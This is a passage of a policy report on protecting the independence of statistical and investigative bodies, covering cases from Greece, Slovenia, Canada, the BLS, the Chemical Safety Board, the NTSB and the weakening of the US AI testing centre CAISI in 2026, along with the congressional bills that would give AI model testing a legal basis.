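Georgiou was therefore vindicated under Greek law in the end, with help from a foreign court. The statute also provided some protection early on, because the government could not stop ELSTAT from publishing the figures. But statisticians who watched the case learned that publishing an honest figure might lead to 15 years in court, and a guarantee of professional independence is less reassuring to someone who expects to spend that long defending it.

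### Slovenia's two laws

In May 2020 the Slovenian government dismissed the director-general of the statistical office without warning or explanation. Ministers made the decision by correspondence the evening before it took effect, and sent the notice by post. The prime minister later hinted on television that the director had been uncooperative. *Independence of official statistics*, by Seljak and Nastav, gives the fullest account. Nastav was the dismissed director, so this is one side's version, although the legal steps they describe do not depend on their opinion of the government.

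Slovenia's statistics law allowed the government to dismiss the director of the statistics office only if poor organisation had seriously disrupted the office's work. But the general civil service law allowed a new government to replace such officials during its first year without giving a reason, and the government used that law to dismiss the director. An administrative court took two and a half years to reject the director's challenge. In October 2023 the Supreme Court held that the two laws could coexist, because the statistics law's protection applied only when the government claimed professional failings, and not to political dismissals under the civil service law.

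Four experts who reviewed Slovenia's statistical system for European statistical authorities in 2023 disagreed, saying that a statistics law's guarantees work only if it prevails over contradictory national laws. They asked the office to clarify the position. The director took the case to the Constitutional Court, but the government had replaced him long before then.

Slovenia reported every year from 2019 to 2022, a period that includes the dismissal, that its statistics law complied with the UN principles. The United Kingdom and Belgium reported in 2022 that their laws no longer complied. Because countries assess themselves, this measure is a better guide to how strictly a government reads its own statute than to how safe its statisticians are.

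### The argument for political control

The Slovenian judges treated the statistical office as one more government department. Chief Justice John Roberts defended a similar view on democratic grounds in *Slaughter*. He argued that a president can answer to voters for what the executive does only if the president can dismiss subordinates. Congress may create expert agencies, he wrote, but it may not "foist those agencies upon the President" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*).

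This argument has some force for statistics. Deciding what to count is political. For the next census, for example, the administration wants to leave some non-citizens out of the count that divides congressional seats among the states and to stop collecting data on race and ethnicity. Even the privacy dispute involves a choice of values, because no formula can determine how much accuracy a country should give up to protect its residents' privacy. Independent officials also sometimes need to be replaced for doing their jobs badly, as the errors at the UK's statistics office show.

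But these points justify political control over what to collect, and dismissal for poor work, more than they justify dismissal for an unwelcome number. Roberts' principle also works differently for statistics, because voters cannot hold a president to account for unemployment if the president controls the published unemployment rate. While a trade minister who carries out the president's policy makes the president more accountable, a statistician who follows the president's wishes has the opposite effect. A sensible law could therefore let the government dismiss a chief statistician for proven incompetence, provided it published its reasons and someone outside the executive could test them.

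### What protected the figures

Career staff probably provided most of the protection for American labor statistics. Trump dismissed the head of the BLS but left the people who calculate the figures, and a deputy from inside the bureau took over. Argentina's government had dismissed the people who calculated its price index, and the index soon became false. The comparison is rough, since Argentina's officials were also willing to threaten economists with prison. But falsifying the American jobs figure would have required many officials to cooperate or stay silent. The vacancies and weaker job protections are therefore more worrying than the dismissal alone would be.

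Opposition from some Senate Republicans ended Antoni's nomination, because the president needed his own party's votes. A former commissioner trusted the eventual nominee. Democrats have had less effect on the other problems. *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with labor, pressed for a hearing on staff losses and vacant leadership posts. However, the majority party sets the committee's agenda.

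Outside replication, such as Cavallo's online index, exposed the Argentine government's tampering with official figures but did not stop it. Replication is more likely to protect a statistical office before anyone has tampered with its figures, because a minister who expects exposure has less to gain from tampering. But replication cannot protect the statistician, and the Census Bureau's figures for small places are hard for anyone else to reproduce.

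Pressure from lenders and investors does not always protect a statistical body's independence. Greece's lenders wanted accurate accounts, which gave the government a reason to let ELSTAT publish them, but the lenders did not prevent Georgiou's prosecution. Argentina saved money on its inflation-linked bonds by misreporting prices. American investors and economists were uneasy about the BLS after McEntarfer's dismissal. This may have influenced the senators who opposed Antoni, but nothing published so far separates its effect from the senators' own doubts.

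Foreign bodies helped Georgiou most, because Greece had accepted the jurisdiction of a court whose judgments it could not easily ignore. The experts who reviewed Slovenia's system could only make recommendations, which came three years after the dismissal. American statisticians have no comparable court abroad, so they depend more on Congress, their colleagues and the judges who interpret removal law.

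## How weak bodies lose to rival agencies

Laws that restrict the removal of officials protect them from the president or minister above them, but not from other agencies. Another agency can take over a statistical body's work, withhold data from it, or persuade the government to give the next assignment to another body. A statistical body can lose most of its influence this way even if its director keeps the job and its statute does not change.

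### Why agencies fight over territory

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the standard account in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought most agency heads care more about autonomy than about getting the largest possible budget, which economists had often assumed was their goal. By autonomy he meant a jurisdiction that nobody else disputes and a mission that the staff share. More money can leave an agency worse off if it brings a rival into the same field or a task that the staff see as outside their mission. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of narcotics enforcement for decades, partly because he feared the work would corrupt his agents.

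Wilson advises agency heads to look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to perform theirs, and be wary of joint ventures. An agency that pools its data with another has to share the credit for success and may be blamed for the other's leak. Two agencies can therefore refuse to cooperate even when both want accurate figures and are acting in good faith.

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter studied why some agencies win these contests by comparing the US Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. He counted an agency as autonomous if politicians let it do what it wanted even when they would have preferred something else. Autonomous agencies had staff who could plan and run new programmes, and a reputation for doing so among groups that otherwise had little in common, such as farmers, scientists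 and women's clubs. A politician who overruled such an agency would have offended all of these groups at once. In 1905 Congress moved about 63 million acres of forest reserves from the Interior Department, whose land office was known for patronage, to Agriculture, whose foresters had scientific standing and allies in the West. Three departments are too few to prove the theory, but this transfer is a clear case of a respected agency taking responsibilities from a discredited one.

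Several weaknesses make it easier for a rival agency to take over a body's work. If the body was not established by statute, the rival needs to persuade only one minister or president to move the work, whereas changing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. If the body has a small budget, it leaves part of its field uncovered, and the rival can argue that somebody has to do that work. If the two agencies share a mandate, decision-makers can turn to whichever one they prefer. If the rival owns the data the body needs, the body can work only as fast as the rival supplies them. And if the body has no supporters outside government, legislators hear no complaints when it loses work.

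### Two registers of American businesses

The US Census Bureau and the BLS each maintain a register of the country's employers. A register lists every workplace with its industry, location and number of workers, and statisticians draw survey samples from it. The Census Bureau relies heavily on federal tax records, while the BLS uses reports that employers file with state governments for unemployment insurance.

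Federal law prevents the BLS from simply copying the Census Bureau's register. The tax authority may disclose tax information only to the recipients and for the purposes that the law names, and the law names the Census Bureau but not the BLS. This restriction also covers much of the register, because the Census Bureau has mixed tax data into it.

Congress had good reasons for this secrecy. It tightened the law in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use tax returns against political opponents. Nixon had also caused an outcry by signing a 1973 order that let the Agriculture Department inspect farmers' returns for statistical purposes. Like statisticians, the tax authority fears that wider sharing would make people report less honestly.

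In 2002 Congress authorised the Census Bureau, the BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, to share business data with one another. Easing the tax restriction required a separate amendment from the committees that write tax law, and successive administrations asked for one but did not get it. Those committees would have had to weaken a rule that protects taxpayers to help agencies that other committees oversee.

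As a result, the two registers differ in how many workplaces they list and how they classify them by industry. This matters most for productivity, which is output divided by hours worked, because the output figures come largely from Census Bureau surveys and the hours figures largely from BLS surveys. Suppose an industry has ten plants, each producing $100 million of goods a year with one million hours of work. Its productivity is $100 an hour. If the BLS classifies two of the plants under another industry, the calculation divides ten plants' output by eight plants' hours and gives $125 an hour.

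This is more a stalemate than a defeat, because the BLS lost nothing it already had. Still, it shows that a data holder can block a statistical agency for decades without being hostile to it, if someone else bears the cost.

### Statistics Canada's computers

In 2011 the Canadian government created Shared Services Canada to run email, data centres and networks for more than 40 departments, expecting to save money and improve security. Statistics Canada was one of those departments, so it needed the new agency's help to add or replace a server, and the agency decided when the work happened and what it cost.

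Wayne Smith, the chief statistician, argued that this gave an outside body an effective veto over what his office could collect, process and publish. The office's confidential records were also stored on machines it no longer controlled. Unable to get the arrangement changed, he resigned in September 2016, six years after Munir Sheikh resigned over the census. Ministers rejected his claim that the office's independence was at risk.

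In 2017 Parliament changed the statistics law to give the chief statistician a five-year term, protection from dismissal without cause, and authority over statistical methods. Ministers could still direct the office on methods, but only openly. The changes protected the office from ministers who wanted different numbers, but they left its computers with Shared Services Canada, the supplier Smith had resigned over.

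Smith's office lost control because it became one of dozens of Shared Services Canada's customers, with no right to buy elsewhere. Shared Services Canada had no interest in producing statistics, and Smith's complaint did not depend on anyone tampering with a figure. The account of the damage comes mostly from Smith himself, and other departments also complained about slow service. But a late server harms a statistical office more than most departments, because the office has promised the public a release date.

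### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990 and modelled it on the NTSB. The board investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants. Like the NTSB, it can issue subpoenas but can only recommend changes. It has a few dozen staff and about $14 million a year, and it often arrives at a site that a larger agency already controls.

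In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caused an explosion that killed 15 people. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), a federal law enforcement agency, and the state fire marshal treated the site as a possible crime scene. The chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board complained to Congress that they had kept his investigators away from important evidence and that their digging had irreversibly altered the site. The board reported in January 2016 that it could not establish what had started the fire. That May, the ATF announced that somebody had set it deliberately.

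The board's statute lets its staff enter a site but does not make criminal investigators step aside. A detective's need to preserve evidence for a trial also sounds more urgent than an engineer's wish to prevent the next explosion, even if the engineer's findings might save more lives.

The board had faced a different problem after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. The Coast Guard and the Interior Department ran the main investigation and controlled the tests on the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should have sealed the well. The board complained that the testers restricted its access but let employees of companies involved in the accident take part. Transocean, the rig's owner, then refused to comply with the board's subpoenas. It pointed out that the board's statute excludes marine oil spills that the NTSB may investigate. A federal appeals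 court ruled for the board in 2014, more than four years after the explosion. The delay showed that an unclear boundary between two agencies also helps the company under investigation.

The board caused some of its own weakness. It took years to finish major reports, its members quarrelled, and its chairman resigned in 2015 under pressure from Congress over his management. A body with a poor reputation has fewer defenders when a rival agency denies it access.

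President Trump's first administration repeatedly asked Congress to abolish the board, but Congress kept funding it. His second administration asked again in 2025, proposing to close the board by the end of September 2026 and arguing that it duplicated the work of the environmental and workplace safety agencies. The board had earlier lost access to evidence because its work overlapped with that of stronger agencies.

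### CAISI in 2026

CAISI, the US government's AI testing unit, started 2026 in a weaker legal position than any of these bodies. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and no statute defined its tasks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it and changed its focus in 2025 without asking Congress. Companies gave it their models by agreement.

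In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI and removed him after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, reports the same motive only as the view of some unnamed officials. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

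In May a notice about CAISI's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Anyone could see that it was gone, but the report that White House officials had ordered its removal relies on unnamed sources.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. A national security memo from the same period discussed AI threats and named security officials but left out CAISI.

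The *Journal* reported the following week that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. Its unnamed sources said one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. They described the order as a victory for him and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who both wanted security to count for more in testing. Other officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and worked closely together.

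CAISI's reports stopped, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says that members of Congress began asking why in August. It is much less certain who wanted the halt, because everything published about Cairncross's motives comes from anonymous sources, some of whom apparently opposed him.

The reasonable case for more secrecy only partly explains the halt. A detailed account of how a new model breaks into computers might help criminals, and CAISI normally published widely because it was in a civilian department. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download and test. An order aimed only at protecting secrets could have let such reports continue.

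### Decisions made without the testers

In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Testing bodies exist to inform this kind of decision, and CAISI was part of the department that made it.

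Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* nevertheless attributes the outcome to a contest among people with influence over the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But he was not among the seven officials Politico listed as taking part in the early discussions. He held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome because nobody in the federal government or at the companies had a legal duty to heed them.

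When the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, it also did not name CAISI as a participant. Fall resigned later that month, after about three months in the job, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who oversees CAISI at the Commerce Department, became its acting head. The department said it could name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

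On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start. Two days later Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers had criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". An unpublished framework makes a territorial dispute hard to settle, because neither Congress nor the agencies' own staff can cite a public text to show who tests what. CAISI did keep a role in the testing, and people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still evaluating new models.

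By October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, and NIST's page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017, used the new term by the end of September. The centre's second new name in under two years left its legal powers unchanged, but frequent renaming makes it harder for an agency to build the reputation that Carpenter describes.

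Trump then created another body, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority either. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. They can rely on the president's attention and on large departments of their own, whereas CAISSI had an acting director who also held another job.

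On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In CNA's summary of the report, an unnamed Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. An unnamed White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Both explanations could be true, but each is favourable to the official's own side. If Lutnick did invite them, Cairncross had a say in running CAISI before the June halt, and the dispute looks less like an outside takeover.

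The Associated Press (AP) reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The basic claim is credible because two news organisations separately heard of closer White House control, but neither report shows what instructions the staff received.

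### Money and staff

CAISI's small budget made it easier to bypass. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts its fiscal 2026 appropriation at up to $10 million. Transformer's count of about $15 million also includes money from a $10 million government technology fund loan, spread over two years.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding, excluding the loan | About $10 million | About eight times as much |
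| Annual funding, including the loan | About $15 million | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |

Both ratios imply that Britain's AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by America's CAISI. The comparison is crude because CAISI may have reported its findings in secret, and the companies chose what to publish. But an agency that wants more money has to show what it can do, and CAISI could no longer do that in public.

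Britain's AISI has no statute either, so legal status cannot explain the difference between them. AISI has had more money and better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and an official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, served as its interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency most likely to become its rival.

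The comparison with the older cases shows which weaknesses CAISI shared with them.

| Body | Own statute | Agencies with related tasks | What others controlled | Main supporters outside government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS (business register) | Yes | Census Bureau | Tax records | Economists and investors |
| Statistics Canada | Yes | None in statistics | Data centres and networks | Researchers and businesses |
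| Chemical Safety Board | Yes | ATF, Coast Guard, safety regulators | Accident sites and evidence | Unions and safety campaigners |
| CAISI | No | National Cyber Director, security agencies | Models and permission to publish | AI developers |

All three older bodies had a statute, but each still needed something that other agencies controlled. A statute did help the Chemical Safety Board survive, because a president who wanted to close it had to ask Congress. Officials could stop CAISI's reports, change its name and redirect its staff without a vote in Congress.

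CAISI's supporters were also awkward to depend on. In June, OpenAI called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities, and discussed its importance with administration officials. OpenAI's support is evidence that CAISI did competent work. But OpenAI is one of the companies CAISI tests, and it needs the White House's goodwill on many other matters. The successful agencies Carpenter studied had allies with conflicting interests, which made it harder to dismiss the agencies as serving one group.

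### Independence or influence

Critics of the move towards the White House fear that political staff will alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter. He expects this to increase secrecy and sideline consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

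The opposing view is that the move could give CAISI influence it lacked before. Its staff tested models, but other people made the decisions about them. If the staff work for Cairncross and Kratsios, their results may reach those decision-makers in time. Associated Press reports that some also expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. AISI's links to the prime minister's office suggest that closeness to power does not by itself ruin an evaluation body.

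These views are partly about different questions. A body that reports confidentially can gain influence inside government and lose credibility outside it, because officials may trust reports that the public cannot read. Confidential intelligence affects cabinet ministers' decisions, for example, but people don't generally treat an intelligence briefing as an independent check on the government. Developers' customers, foreign governments and members of Congress also cannot use test results they never see.

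So far there is more evidence of the loss than of the gain. The reports have stopped, two directors have left, and staff reportedly now answer to a second set of superiors. No public decision since October shows that CAISSI's findings changed what the White House did, but this is only weak evidence that they had no effect, since such an effect would be hard to see from outside.

The informality of the arrangement is also a problem. A written transfer could specify who controls the tests, who may change a report and when the centre may publish. Staff who answer to the White House by custom have no such rules to cite if someone asks them to soften a result. The case for the more hopeful view would be much stronger if CAISSI resumed publication, especially if it published a finding that embarrassed the administration or a favoured company.

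### Bills to give the centre a statute

The bill that made the most progress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would put CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

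Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule stops introduced bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was then $20 million. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The bill would order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members of Congress had discussed moving it from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War Department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault with a profitable product.

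A wider draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million and moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it within the Commerce Department. It would also have made CAISI license the private auditors that examine AI models. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would have overridden state AI laws. The two sponsors turned parts of it into the FRONTIER Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates to 23 July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

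Other bills would give the work to the centre's rivals. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine them, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year. By contrast, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, which would favour CAISSI.

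Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has both, and his bill would also give it a legal right of access, which CAISI never had. If Congress passed the bill without also passing a law for CAISSI, testing would be compulsory but the civilian centre would have little left to do.

None of these bills had become law by the end of November. Obernolte still hoped to pass a version with $100 million a year for the centre before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Bills not passed by then lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*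 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Congress also has internal disputes over jurisdiction. The science committee handled the bill for CAISI, the homeland security committee has Lieu's bill, and the energy and intelligence committees have Gottheimer's. A single AI panel could choose between these bills, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against creating such a panel to protect their jurisdictions.

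## Whether the body that measures should also enforce

Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would both find a model's faults and decide the remedy. Statisticians have tried for more than a century to keep those jobs separate, because they think people and firms tell the truth only to a body that cannot punish them for it. Regulators reply that a body without the power to punish gets only the information that people and firms want to give it.

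### The statistical-purpose rule

The statistical-purpose rule allows a statistical office to use what people and firms tell it only to produce statistics, never against them. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer 2009) traces the American rule to the late nineteenth century, when officials wanted businesses to answer their inquiries fully. Congress was also creating agencies to regulate railways and break up monopolies, and those agencies soon realized that the statisticians' files would be useful to them.

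In the early 1900s the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the census director to open manufacturers' returns to the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies. The director refused because his staff had promised secrecy, and the cabinet backed him. Congress then wrote that secrecy into the law for the 1910 census, but only for businesses. During the First World War officials used households' answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. Congress extended the protection to individuals in 1929.

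Some of the best evidence that the rule improves answers comes from an agency that wanted to break it. In the late 1950s, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the Census Bureau for the returns of companies they suspected of antitrust violations. Edward Goldfield, a senior census official, suggested that they put the FTC's name on a copy of the census form and use their legal powers to make the companies fill it in. According to Goldfield, they said this wouldn't work because companies answered the Census Bureau honestly and would be less honest with the FTC. Goldfield recalled this in 1991, and he had been on the Census Bureau's side of the dispute. But the FTC later subpoenaed the copies of census forms that companies kept in their own files, which fits his account.

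One of those companies, St. Regis Paper, took the FTC to the Supreme Court and lost six to three in 1961. The majority held that the law restricted what officials did with census returns and did not protect a company's own copies. While the case was pending, the census director, Richard Scammon, complained that some of the largest companies had stopped reporting for a few basic series and that others were more reluctant to volunteer data. He gave no figures, and he was trying to persuade the Justice Department to back down. Congress sided with the statisticians in 1962 and barred courts from ordering companies to hand over their copies.

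The Bureau of Mines, which collected oil statistics, had weaker legal protection. Its questionnaire was voluntary, and companies could tick a box to keep their answers confidential. In 1957 the Justice Department demanded the files anyway for a price-fixing investigation of the oil companies. The bureau's director warned that one large company's refusal to report could make the statistics worthless, but his superiors overruled him. An official in the president's budget office wrote in 1958, "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better".

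His memo also shows why the harm from breaking the rule is hard to measure. Companies that do not know about a breach keep answering as before, so a statistical office may see no loss of candour until somebody reveals the breach.

### The census and the removal of Japanese Americans

In 1939 the FBI and military intelligence asked for access to individual census records. The census director, William Lane Austin, resisted, and President Roosevelt dropped the idea before the 1940 census. The administration forced Austin to retire early in 1941. Within days of taking office, his successor, J.C. Capt, began working to relax the law. He succeeded in March 1942, when the Second War Powers Act allowed the commerce secretary to give any of the department's records to any agency "for use in connection with the conduct of the war".

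In January 1942, before the Act, Capt told the bureau's advisers that if the defence authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans, "I would give them further means of checking individuals". Anderson and Seltzer show in *Discussion* that he also instructed the bureau's chief statistician to help the army, which was preparing to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The bureau supplied counts of residents of "Japanese race" for areas as small as a city block. These counts identified nobody by name, as Kenneth Prewitt, a later census director, points out in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau helped make the Japanese American internment possible*, but they showed the army which blocks to search.

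The bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., after the Secret Service asked about them in August 1943, citing the president's safety. Anderson and Seltzer made the documents public in 2007. The bureau had apologised in 2000 for sharing the counts, but the documents were the first confirmation that it had shared information about individuals, according to History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*.

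How often this happened is disputed. Seltzer told Scientific American that officials were probably following an established routine in 1943, because they met the request with so little red tape (*The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*). For business records, Anderson and Seltzer found at least 31 requests from war agencies in about 14 weeks of 1942. Charles Louis Kincannon, who ran the bureau when the 1943 documents came out, objects that they mistake disorganised archives for signs of a conspiracy (Kincannon 2009, *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*). His objection concerns missing records and does not challenge the surviving documents.

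The 1943 disclosure was legal, as Fordham University notes, because Congress had suspended the rule protecting individual answers. Releasing the block counts did not require the suspension, since the rule did not cover totals. Regulators and police had wanted the records for years, but the head of the statistical office led the campaign to release them. Separating measurement from enforcement in law gave little protection once the president had replaced the director who believed in it.

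The wartime provision lapsed in 1947, and the 1929 protections applied again. Since 2002 the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress re-enacted in 2018, has covered other statistical agencies too. It bars an agency that collects data under a pledge of confidentiality from disclosing them in identifiable form for any non-statistical use without the respondent's informed consent. The Census Bureau now tells the public that answers "cannot be used against you in any way", as *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (2022) quotes it.

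Congress can suspend the rule again, and after the September 2001 attacks it weakened the protection of individual records held by the National Center for Education Statistics. The rule also barely covers totals for small areas. In 2004 it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code. The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs, which Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". They want statistical offices to treat any table detailed enough to locate a vulnerable group as a separate kind of risk.

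### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB applies the same separation to accidents, where the people who know most about the cause may also be to blame for it. Congress voted in 1974 to make the board independent of the Department of Transportation, starting in 1975. The board can only recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can write safety rules, ground aircraft and fine airlines, decides which aviation recommendations to adopt.

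Two legal provisions partly offset this weakness. Under a form of "comply or explain", the transportation secretary must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, with either a timetable for carrying it out or reasons for refusing all or part of it. The board must also report to Congress each year on the response to every recommendation, under *49 USC 1117*.

Another provision protects candour by barring anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over an accident. A manufacturer can therefore help the board find a design fault without the board's report being used against it in such a lawsuit. The protection is limited, because courts do admit the investigators' factual reports, and a victim's lawyers can obtain the underlying documents from the manufacturer.

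The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) relies on manufacturers, airlines and unions because they have expertise that it lacks. It invites them to join an investigation as parties. Under NTSB guidance, the board has complete discretion over whom to admit, and its decisions cannot be appealed. Parties send technical staff, who work under the board's investigators. Lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers cannot take part. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties check the factual reports for accuracy but do not help with the analysis. They can submit their own view of the cause, which the board publishes.

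Critics have long attacked this arrangement. Salon (1999) complained that the companies with the most to lose financially were helping to determine the cause of a crash. The board's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a study from RAND, a research institute. That study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage the integrity of an investigation, or appear to. It also found that poor training, equipment and facilities threatened the board's ability to lead its own investigations. These weaknesses make the conflicts more serious, because an investigator who knows less than the manufacturer's engineers may not notice what they leave out.

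Defenders reply that the parties' interests conflict with one another as well as with the public's. An airline wants to blame the aircraft, its manufacturer wants to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will contradict both, so each has a reason to expose what the others conceal. This check works less well if all the parties prefer the same answer, such as a cause for which nobody can sue them. Excluding the victims' representatives removes the people most likely to challenge such an answer.

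A recent investigation shows both the limits of relying on cooperation and the reasons for protecting it. In January 2024 a panel came off a Boeing 737 in flight, and the National Transportation Safety Board eventually found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Two months after the accident, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not named the workers on the team responsible for such panels. The board had failed to get the names for weeks, but under public pressure from Congress Boeing supplied them the same day. Homendy then warned that the attention on individual workers might stop them from talking to her investigators, and she told her staff to protect the workers' identities.

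The share of recommendations that recipients accept depends on how one counts. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed 67 in 2025 after acceptable action and 9 after unacceptable action, an acceptance rate of 88 per cent. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gives an older rate of almost 82 per cent for more than 12,100 recommendations. These rates overstate how often recipients comply, because the board usually takes several years to close a recommendation and the 2025 rate leaves out those still open. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations.

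Recipients can act quickly when they want to. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* says the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB issued 50 more in January 2026. Six months later, its chairwoman was still pressing for action on them (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

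The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may refuse a safety recommendation for reasons other than complacency. A committee of the National Academies noted that people who criticise the FAA for inaction seldom consider the legal requirements it must meet before it can issue a rule. The National Transportation Safety Board can recommend whatever would prevent the next crash, but the FAA also has to justify the cost. If investigators had to justify that cost themselves, they might recommend less.

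The fact that recommendations were accepted does not prove that separating investigation from enforcement made the witnesses more honest, because nobody has run a similar board with the power to fine. The Chemical Safety Board has had trouble getting evidence, which shows that separation alone is not enough to obtain it.

### A report that protects its sender

NASA runs a reporting system that addresses the problem of candour more directly. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

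The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 to spread safety warnings. It soon concluded that pilots would be more willing to report their mistakes to an organisation that could not suspend their licences. NASA has no power over pilots, so the FAA paid it to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

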